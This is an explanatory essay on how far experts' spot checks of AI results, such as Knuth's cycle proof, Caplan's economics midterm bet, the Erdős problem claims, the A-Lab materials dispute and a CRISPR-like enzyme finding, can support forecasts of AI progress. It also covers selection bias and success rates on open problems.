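# Do experts' spot checks of AI claims in their own fields forecast wider AI progress?

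## What is an expert spot check, and what is it used to argue?

When someone reports that an AI system has proved a theorem, passed an exam or discovered a material, experts in that field often check the claim, and many then comment on AI as a whole. The Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth did both in a short note, *Claude's Cycles* (2026). He had spent several weeks on a puzzle about a network of m³ points, each with three one-way arrows leading to other points in a regular pattern. The task is to divide the arrows into three closed loops that each pass through every point once. A friend, Filip Stappers, gave the puzzle to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. After about an hour, Claude had written a program that produced correct loops for small odd values of m, and Stappers then confirmed that it worked for every odd value up to 101. Knuth proved that the method works for all odd m above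 1. He also wrote, in his opening paragraph, that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

People disagree about how far a proof about one construction can support an opinion about a whole technology, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions.

In a spot check, a specialist tests one or a few AI claims in their own field. The specialist chooses a case or takes one from the news, then judges the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different systems, or versions of one system a year apart, are tested on the same questions. In a controlled trial, researchers assign some people to work with an AI system and others to work without it, then compare how well they do. The improvement from using AI is called uplift. A forecasting survey asks many people for dates or probabilities for the same list of future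 events, without testing any system.

The line between spot checks, benchmarks and trials is not perfectly sharp. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, predicts in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that more benchmarks will come to look like repeated case studies. The group's collection of unsolved mathematics problems is meant partly to find AI solutions that deserve a close look. A spot check can also use some of the controls of a trial. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers copied the chatbot's answers by hand onto an exam sheet and mixed it in with those of 200 students, so that the graders did not know which one came from a machine. ChatGPT narrowly passed, with 20.5 points out of 40. The researchers declined to conclude that it understood computer science, since similar questions and solutions were widely available online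 and might have been in its training data.

### Three inferences from one case

That restraint is unusual. People who cite a spot check tend to draw some mixture of these conclusions from it:

1. The claim is true, or false, or inflated. The proof holds, or the material is not new.
2. AI systems can, or cannot, do work of this kind across the field, or in other fields.
3. AI will, or will not, improve quickly from here.

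A specialist has the knowledge of the field needed to judge the claim. Generalising from the result also requires knowing how the case was chosen and whether abilities in different areas go together. There is some evidence that they do. Epoch AI reports that benchmark scores correlate strongly even across fields that look unrelated, but leaves open why. There may be an underlying general ability, or companies may work hard on many areas separately. In the second case, a success in mathematics would reveal little about an area that nobody had worked on. A forecast also requires a rate of change, which a test on a single date can't provide.

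An expert can judge an AI's work soundly and still make a forecast that turns out wrong. In early 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan tested fellow economist Alex Tabarrok's claim that AI could already outdo most of their economics students. As *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* describes, Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm, for which he already had an answer key and a grading curve. He expected a C-minus, but it scored 31 out of 100, a D.

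Caplan's test was careful for a spot check, and he published every question, every answer, his mark and his reason for it. Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were clear. Asked about trade between American and Mexican workers, it reasoned that Americans have a comparative advantage in steel because they make more of it per hour. That is absolute advantage, whereas comparative advantage depends on how much of one good a worker gives up to make another. The test also had weaknesses. Caplan admitted that he knew he was grading ChatGPT, and a few questions depended on what particular writers in his course had argued. One reader, a retired civil engineer who tried the questions, was fairly sure that Caplan would have given him a lower mark than ChatGPT, and equally sure that he would have done much better after taking the classes. Still, the D is a sound finding about ChatGPT's performance on that exam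 in that month.

Caplan then turned it into a forecast, betting $500 that by 30 January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms. He explained in *AI Bet!* that he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked more like mass hysteria than good sense. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, took the other side of the bet. He notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

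About three months after the D, a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. It scored 73, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected something like a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. To test whether the model had memorised his published answers, he gave it an exam from a new course, and it got the top score (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

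The exam grade of D was accurate, but it had very little to do with the forecast. The forecaster relied on a base rate drawn from other technologies, and the exam result only made the forecaster more confident.

The A also did not settle what GPT-4 could do in economics. That same spring, an economics teacher at the University of Rochester gave it nine questions from recent final exams, and it scored 4 points out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. Both results may be honestly reported, but neither shows how well GPT-4 did across the whole subject.

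### Capability, elicitation and calibration

One problem is that a test records what a system did, while the argument is usually about its capability, meaning what it can do under good conditions. Elicitation means creating those conditions through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and more computing time.

The story behind Knuth's note has a good deal of elicitation in it. Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on errors, and reminded it again and again to write down its progress. When he asked it to go on to even values of m, it got stuck, and by the end it could no longer write and run its own test programs properly, so he gave up. A later session of about four hours went better, particularly once he suggested a piece of Google software suited to the search, but it still produced no general solution. Then another friend, Ho Boon Suan, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex to generate a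 program that worked for every even value he tried from 8 upwards, and the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that it always does. All of this took about a week. Anyone who had stopped at the first failed session would have had a true record of one test and a badly mistaken idea of what AI systems could do with the problem. (How much of the difference came from better prompting and how much from different models, the story does not allow one to separate.)

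Small choices in a test's design can also affect the results. A reader of Caplan's blog pointed out that his true-or-false format made the model give a verdict before reasoning, and suggested having it list the relevant points first. GPT-4's answers partly support this, since it did worst on two questions where it opened with the wrong verdict and then defended it. Still, GPT-4 got its A in the same format in which ChatGPT got a D, so the format cannot explain the gap between them.

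Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will occur. After the A, Caplan gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning the bet by luck. The outcome of that one bet can't show whether his estimate was good. Judging that would require a long list of his forecasts with probabilities attached, and people who publish spot checks seldom leave one.

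### Which experts?

The phrase "domain expert" is also ambiguous. Writers use it both for specialists in the field where the AI is being tested, such as virologists, number theorists or labour economists, and for AI researchers, whose domain is AI itself. "Experts doubt it" can therefore mean that chemists doubt a claim about chemistry or that machine-learning researchers doubt a claim about machine learning.

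Appeals to authority blur the difference between expertise in a scientific field and expertise in AI or forecasting. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, a forum post built around a survey of AI researchers, urges readers to trust people with expertise in AI or forecasting over bloggers without it. By that standard, a distinguished chemist writing about the future of AI is closer to the bloggers. In *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, the pseudonymous materials researcher titotal moves from checking AI claims in that field to doubting that superintelligence is near, and admits to having little experience of machine learning.

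AI researchers have the opposite gap, since they know AI but often not the field it is applied to. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* attributes their overconfidence to a belief it calls the central dogma of deep learning, the approach behind most current AI. The belief is that solving a new type of problem only requires collecting training examples and applying the same general methods. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask what makes chemistry hard. This criticism explains why people turn to specialists, but it is about a culture and does not measure anyone's forecasts.

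### Why people trust specialists' checks

People turn to specialists because AI errors can be hard for anyone else to see. In April 2023, Knuth (2023) had a student put twenty questions to ChatGPT. One asked why the program Mathematica gives the wrong value for a certain binomial coefficient, a quantity that normally counts the ways of choosing some items from a larger set. ChatGPT replied that the value was undefined and that Mathematica wrongly returns 0. The right answer is 0, which has been accepted for more than fifty years, and Mathematica returns 1. The mistakes were written in what Knuth called "marvelous English prose", and most readers would have missed them.

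Another question was where in Japan the sun would be directly overhead on 4 July. ChatGPT named a spot near Kagoshima, at about 30 degrees north, but the sun is never directly overhead that far north. Knuth, who could check the binomial answer expertly, wrote that he did not remember enough physics to check this one, and a correspondent had to tell him it was wrong.

Specialists also know what their field has already done. In October 2025, a mathematician pointed out that several of Paul Erdős's "open" problems, which GPT-5 had supposedly solved, already had published solutions.

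### Gell-Mann amnesia

Specialists often find claims in their own fields to be inflated. A popular argument for also doubting claims that nobody has checked comes from *Why Speculate?*, a speech about the news media by the novelist Michael Crichton (2002). He described a reader who finds a newspaper article on a subject he knows well hopelessly wrong, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, then turns the page and believes the foreign news. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it, and joked that the famous name made it sound more important. *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite* (Cook, 2021) defines it as trusting a source in one area while forgetting how unreliable it is in another. Many people recognise themselves in this shrewd observation, but Crichton gave no measurements and had warned his audience to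 expect "a series of bald assertions".

People use expert spot checks to argue that experts should discount AI claims in every field, not only their own. Crichton said that in ordinary life, we soon discount everything we hear from someone who consistently exaggerates. By the same reasoning, if physicists find the AI claims about physics inflated, and chemists find the same in chemistry, it would be amnesia for either to go on believing the headlines about biology.

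Some critics of AI reason in much this way. In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus starts with particular press stories, including one about a system that had only approximated a much simplified physics problem, and then turns to exaggeration by leading figures in AI over several decades. *Against credulous AI hype*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that readers should treat every model release as advertising. Its best example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model reported to turn Firefox bugs into full working attacks 72% of the time. The post explains that the test left out some of the browser's critical defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. Without those two bugs, the rate was 4.4%.

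That is a good reason to read the next announcement closely, but a much weaker reason to think that the technology itself will disappoint. The pages of a newspaper share editors, deadlines and habits, so a bad page is fair evidence about the next one. Announcements from one AI company share a marketing department and investors, so it makes sense to be generally skeptical of the company's unsupported claims. But the systems' abilities depend on other things, such as whether good training data exist and whether answers are easy to check, and these vary from field to field. Some results can also be checked without trusting the announcer. Within days of Knuth's note, Kim Morrison had put Knuth's proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

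The analogy is also weaker because AI can improve faster than a newspaper is likely to. A newspaper that is careless in January will probably still be careless in April, but ChatGPT's D in January was a poor predictor of GPT-4's A in the spring.

A commenter on *Against credulous AI hype* adds that its standards should apply in both directions, since prominent researchers have for years confidently announced fundamental limits of language models without a great record of being right. If past exaggeration lowers a speaker's credibility, past dismissal should too. Crichton would have gone further and not trusted specialists as forecasters at all. In the same speech, he lists them with television pundits as people the public wrongly thinks know the future. His main evidence was one selected case, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, whose major predictions he judged to be nearly all wrong.

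## How accurately do specialists judge the claim in front of them?

Specialists are mostly good at judging finished work, which is easier than forecasting, but they are better at some parts of it than others. They have to judge separately whether a claim is true, whether it is new, and how much it matters. In three well-documented disputes between 2023 and 2026, people argued mainly about what was new.

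### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to track them. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explained, and old solutions often turn up. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and some of those had been solved years earlier.

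In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University looked at problem 339 and thought it seemed too easy to still be open. Instead of searching Google for the missing reference, as he would have in the past, he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts.

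Sellke wrote, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems in a since-deleted post, quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and Bloom called Weil's announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported.

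Bloom was right, and he could tell without checking any proofs because he knew what "open" meant on his own website. But his correction showed little about GPT-5's ability. Nobody had tested whether it could prove the ten results itself, and its search had turned up useful results that Google searches had not. Such searches can be hard. Google's Gemini model later found that an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper had solved problem 1089 without the paper's author noticing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call these models "just a search engine", since one had pointed him to a result that got him unstuck.

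Two months later the same thing happened to two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing. They were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone to search the literature more thoroughly.

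Bloom, the specialist who corrected OpenAI in October, had the same kind of gap in his own records. His website had also listed 333 as open, and it took a larger group of readers to fill the gap. Specialists can also lose track of their own work. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, contributed a supposedly unpublished problem to the First Proof challenge in early 2026. He had overlooked a partial proof on an old version of his website.

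By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. A literature check can show that a result is old, but it can't prove that a result is new, only make that increasingly likely.

When a problem already has a published solution, it is also unclear how the model reached its answer. GPT-5.2's answer to problem 333 is as impressive as a solution to an open problem if the model worked it out without drawing on the 1977 paper, but much less impressive if it partly reproduced a proof from its training data.

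### What a proof checker settles

For problem 728, Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to verify that the proof was logically valid. Mathematicians check proofs this way in formal languages such as Lean, which Kim Morrison used for Knuth's proof. A person or an AI system first has to write both the theorem and its proof in the formal language.

This is better than any human referee on correctness, because even very good mathematicians make mistakes when they read proofs. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known mathematician alive, replied that the argument had a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn convinced him that it did not.

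Proof checkers also help with the volume of AI-written mathematics. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system wrote and checked and that no human will ever read. If such a paper came with a formal proof, a mathematician could read only the statement of the theorem.

Someone still has to read the formal statement, because a proof checker confirms a proof of what was typed, which may not be what was meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero), because negative numbers aren't natural numbers. Dividing by zero also gives 0. Experienced users know these conventions and work around them, but a careless translation can turn a hard question into a trivial one, and Lean will then accept a valid proof of the trivial one. Erdős's problems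 are especially prone to this because he often stated them ambiguously. Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, and anyone who translates one into Lean has to do the same.

A formal proof also doesn't show that a theorem is new. A correct formal proof for problem 333 would have passed Lean's check on Christmas morning, even though Erdős's paper had settled the problem 48 years earlier.

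People also have to judge how important a result is. Sutherland thinks solving a typical Erdős problem has no wider implications. The great exception so far is the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed Erdős's conjecture about it, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. OpenAI published the result with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

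OpenAI chose to publish those comments, so a cautious reader might discount them a little. But within days mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems, which is better evidence of importance than anyone's opinion. Most people comment on an AI result before such evidence is available.

### The A-Lab materials

Chemists have no tool like Lean. In November 2023, a group at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic materials it attempted over 17 days. It made two more with some human help. The targets came from databases of compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software determined whether each target had formed.

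The software based that decision on X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so a powder produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give, then adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match shows that the proposed structure could be there, but other structures may match just as well. A careful chemist therefore also checks whether the pattern fits known compounds that the same ingredients might have formed.

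Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London (UCL), soon challenged the results on X. He then reviewed all 43 materials with colleagues at UCL and Princeton. A-Lab's team had classed seven as partial successes and 36 as full successes, where a full success meant that the target made up more than half of the powder by weight. Solid-state chemists normally want a much purer sample before they announce a new compound. The review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reported faults in the analysis of 35 of the 36 full successes, often more than one.

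| Fault | Number of the 36 "successes" |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted ordering, when a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Very poor match to the X-ray data | 18 |
| Structure used for the match differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Compound already in the standard crystal database | 3 |

The most common fault involves disordered compounds. In many crystals, two metals share the same set of positions at random, but the database from which A-Lab took its targets contains no such compounds. Its predictions place every atom in a definite position, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound can look like a new material.

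One of A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how the critics reasoned. Its X-ray pattern lacked the extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, that would have appeared if the magnesium and nickel atoms had taken up their predicted places. The critics then looked at the spacing of the atoms. In a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, the size of the crystal's repeating unit should shrink in proportion to the nickel content, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A-Lab's structure file gave 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, which matches a random mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Chemists have studied those mixtures for years.

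Five other targets were compounds of lead and antimony with a third metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

The critics' evidence was stronger for some compounds than for others. For Mg₃NiO₄, they could point to expected peaks that were missing. They had no such evidence for the compound containing lead, tin and antimony, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. They relied instead on Occam's razor, arguing that there is no need to suppose a new compound if known ones can explain the data. That is a fair rule for claims of discovery, but it shows only that A-Lab had not proved its case. The critics also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that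 their own fits were definitive.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World reported that he acknowledged a human could do "a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In *Author Correction*, later published in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave up the claim of novelty. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. But after re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they maintained that the platform had reached the right conclusion for 36 of its 40 remaining successes, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers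 assessed this re-analysis.

The critics therefore won the argument about novelty. Two groups of specialists also examined whether A-Lab had made the materials it claimed, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same experiments. The critics found faults in 35 of 36 cases, while the Berkeley group upheld 36 of 40. The groups were partly answering different questions. A conclusion can be right even if a poor fit fails to prove it. The Berkeley group had also accepted disordered versions of some targets, which the critics counted as known compounds. Even so, someone who read only the critics in early 2024 would have thought less of the platform than someone who read only the correction.

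Neither group thought the whole system had failed. Leeman and colleagues were impressed that robots could take over the laborious steps and that AI could suggest reasonable recipes from the literature. They thought the weakness was in the automated reading of X-ray patterns and in predictions that ignored disorder. They also noted that other chemists had reported three of the compounds only after the prediction system's copy of the crystal database was made. Those three were no longer new, but the system had predicted them without having them in its data, which counts in its favour.

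### The CRISPR-like system

In A-Lab's case, anyone with the training could look up the older compounds. In September 2026, a biologist used work that his group had not yet published to challenge an AI discovery.

Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that over 21 hours the agents went through more than 200,000 known examples and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic announced the find in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like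 repeats* (2026) and said that its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

Outside biologists quickly judged how important the results were. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. His point was hard to dispute, because Anthropic's own scientists didn't know what the system does.

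The system's novelty was more complicated to judge, because parts of it had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had described the enzyme in one jumbo phage and a non-coding stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic claimed that Claude had recognised the repeats in that stretch and connected them with a neighbouring gene for a partner protein.

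Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had made the same CRISPR-like discovery as Anthropic more than a year earlier. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and he and his colleagues called the systems "jumbotrons". "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, in an article that Scripps News also ran as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre had an interest in the matter, but New York Times reporters reviewed his messages, figures and other records, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years and said many people in the field knew about them.

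Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any published work describing the system. Both sides can be right, because a small circle of specialists already knew of the find, though it was new to the literature. No literature search, by a person or an AI agent, would have revealed that they knew.

It is harder to tell what the overlap shows about Claude. Mestre had used it heavily in his research and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about jumbotrons. He raised the possibility that a later model had trained on this material. Anthropic said that Claude does not train on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Mestre said he could not show that his work had reached the model. He thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif"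 iddiası* (2026), he argued that Claude had received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared.

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar point about the people involved. Anthropic's paper had six authors, four of them senior molecular biologists, and the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, by contrast, thought that letting the system judge for itself what was interesting in the data was "a real shift". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while it read the raw DNA, and links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This evidence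 is relevant, but it comes from Anthropic, which had not described its exact prompts when the dispute began.

If neither the model nor the people directing it knew of the Copenhagen work, Mestre's objection makes Claude look better, because its agents would have picked out in less than a day something that a specialist group had also thought worth years of study. If his drafts did reach the model, the result is very little evidence that it can discover things. Mestre could establish that the two findings matched because he knew the genes and the viruses. He also doubted that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly by themselves, but that is a judgment about AI, and his knowledge of phages does little to settle it. The training data and the prompts, which Anthropic has, would settle it.

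### How often specialists agree

These disputes became famous partly because someone had a decisive objection, so they can't show how reliable specialists usually are. Having several experts judge the same things helps to measure that reliability.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in AI safety research, where AI researchers are themselves the specialists. Experienced researchers compared pairs of research proposals and said which one they preferred. They discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark kept only judgments the researchers said they held with strong confidence, leaving 92 pairs. Even then, estimated agreement among humans was 77%.

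Random guessing would give 50%, so 77% is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. An experienced researcher would disagree with the benchmark's answer on roughly one pair in four. Agreement would presumably be lower without the discussion and the confidence filter, and most experts who comment on an AI result in the news have had neither. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, well below the human figure, though with 92 pairs, luck could easily move its score by five points in either direction.

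These researchers were judging which idea deserved pursuit, before anyone had done the work. That is similar to judging whether a result is important, but very different from checking whether a proof is valid or a compound is already in a database. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Bloom had a one-in-four chance of being mistaken about the Erdős papers, because he could point to references that anyone could read.

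The same difference matters for bias. Bloom, Palgrave and Mestre all knew they were judging an AI system's work, unlike the graders of the 2023 computer science exam, who could not tell which answers came from ChatGPT. An expert's like or dislike of the hype can't change whether a 1977 paper exists or an X-ray pattern has a peak, but it can much more easily affect whether the expert calls a result "incremental" or "intriguing". A reader who wants to rely on such descriptions would do well to ask several experts, preferably before those experts know who or what did the work.

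## How much can a few selected cases show?

Specialists who grade blind, agree with each other and get every verdict right can still form a false picture of AI, because other people usually choose the cases they see. Two counts from 2026 show how much that choice matters. In May, Google DeepMind researchers reported that an AI agent run on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems had settled nine of them, or 2.5% (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) instead covered mathematics papers posted between March and August whose authors said that AI had contributed to the mathematics. Those papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, of which the papers' authors described 510, or 71%, as fully solved.

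Better models may explain some of the gap, since the papers kept appearing into August. But mathematicians also rarely write a paper to report that an AI system made no progress.

### How cases reach a specialist

Developers mostly announce successes. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains of severe reporting bias in the public evidence about AI and mathematics, and says that the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help often go unreported. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*) on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each solution, but not how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that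 the company had tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but OpenAI did not disclose how many.

The cost per solution depends heavily on how many problems OpenAI tried, and that number is missing. At $2,000 per problem, the same ten proofs would have cost OpenAI $4,000 each if it had tried 20 problems and $200,000 each if it had tried 1,000.

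A selected success is good evidence that a system can do something at least once. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture would be just as correct if the same model had failed on 500 other problems. The number of attempts behind the reported successes matters for estimating how often the system succeeds, how much a success costs, or whether it is likely to work on the next problem.

Critics, by contrast, circulate claims that proved wrong, such as the ten "solved" Erdős problems of October 2025, and seldom write about results that held up. Someone who reads only debunkings will underestimate how often AI systems succeed, even if every debunking is accurate.

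Journalists look for surprises. A famous proof or an absurd mistake makes a good story, but a system that does roughly what people expected makes a poor one. Press coverage can therefore make AI seem more erratic than it is. It is harder to say whether coverage makes AI seem better or worse overall, because that depends on what readers already expect.

People who write tests add a less obvious bias by favoring questions that current models can't answer, since a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions released in 2025, generally excluded candidate questions that leading models got right. This filtering makes the models look weaker than they would on an ordinary set of expert questions.

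Selecting questions that a model got wrong can also make later progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The test-writers run it once and throw out the 300 or so questions it gets right, so its score on the remaining 700 is zero. If they run the same model again, it will get about 210 of those right, a score of 30% without any improvement. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, but a newer model's first score on such a test will still reflect both real improvement and this rebound.

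*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were all open as of August 2026, has a milder version of the same filter. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still open. AI systems had already solved several of the site's most famous problems, including the unit distance problem, so these could not be included. A low score shows that a model does poorly on hard problems that both mathematicians and earlier AI systems had left unsolved, but not that it does poorly on research mathematics in general.

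### Success rates on the Erdős problems

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported trying its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Gemini checked its own answers, which left 212 candidates. Human experts graded 200 of them and found 13 that were correct in a meaningful sense.

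These numbers give several defensible success rates. Thirteen out of 200 graded answers is 6.5%, and 13 out of 700 conjectures is 1.9%. But most of the 13 had older solutions that nobody had recorded on the site. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones, so the rate for new solutions is 4 in 700, or 0.6%. The February version of the paper, which moved one problem from the new group to the old, had counted five new and eight old. Counts of new solutions tend to shrink because people keep finding earlier solutions in old papers.

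Even 0.6% is an imperfect measure of how well Gemini proves open conjectures. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a database labelled the 700 problems "open", but nobody had independently confirmed that they were. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they dealt with had stayed on the list because they were obscure rather than hard.

Two specialists checking the same system in the same month could have got very different results, depending on how the answers they checked were selected. One who picked at random from the 200 graded answers would have had a 93.5% chance of getting one that was wrong or missed the point of the problem, while one who checked an answer that the team chose to announce would almost certainly have found it correct.

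DeepMind's May study, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, avoided much of the grading by requiring proofs in Lean. It used every Erdős statement in a public collection of formal conjectures, so the researchers did not pick the easy ones, although volunteers had chosen which problems to translate. The success rate again depends on what counts as a problem. The nine statements the agent settled belong to seven numbered Erdős problems, because some problems have several parts. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, the agent had settled two out of three parts of one, and only a variant of the main question in another.

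Selected cases can also make comparisons between AI systems misleading. In the same study, the researchers ran a much simpler agent on the nine solved statements. This agent wrote proofs and corrected them using Lean's error messages. It solved all nine, but cost more on the harder ones. This doesn't show that the simple agent is as good as the full one, because the researchers tested it only on problems the full agent had already solved. They didn't test whether it could solve any of the other 344.

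The agent did better on a different collection, proving 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a large catalogue of number patterns and open questions about them. The same system's "success rate on open problems" in the same paper could therefore be 2.5% or 8.9%, depending on where the problems came from.

These rates also no longer describe what AI can do. By October 2026, OpenAI had published a newer model's solutions to hundreds of open questions.

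### What the numbers can rule out

When there are only a few successes, luck can affect the measured success rate a good deal. A 95% interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The table uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well when successes are rare. The last row is for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős.

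| Test | Solved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, new solutions only | 4 of 700 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | 1.3% to 4.8% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, integer sequences | 44 of 492 | 8.9% | 6.7% to 11.8% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | 0.8% to 10% |

The intervals account only for chance variation. They are calculated as if the problems were drawn at random from a larger pool of similar problems, but none of these sets were chosen that way. They don't correct for volunteers' preference for translating short statements into Lean, or for a solution that later turns out to have been published in a 1970s journal.

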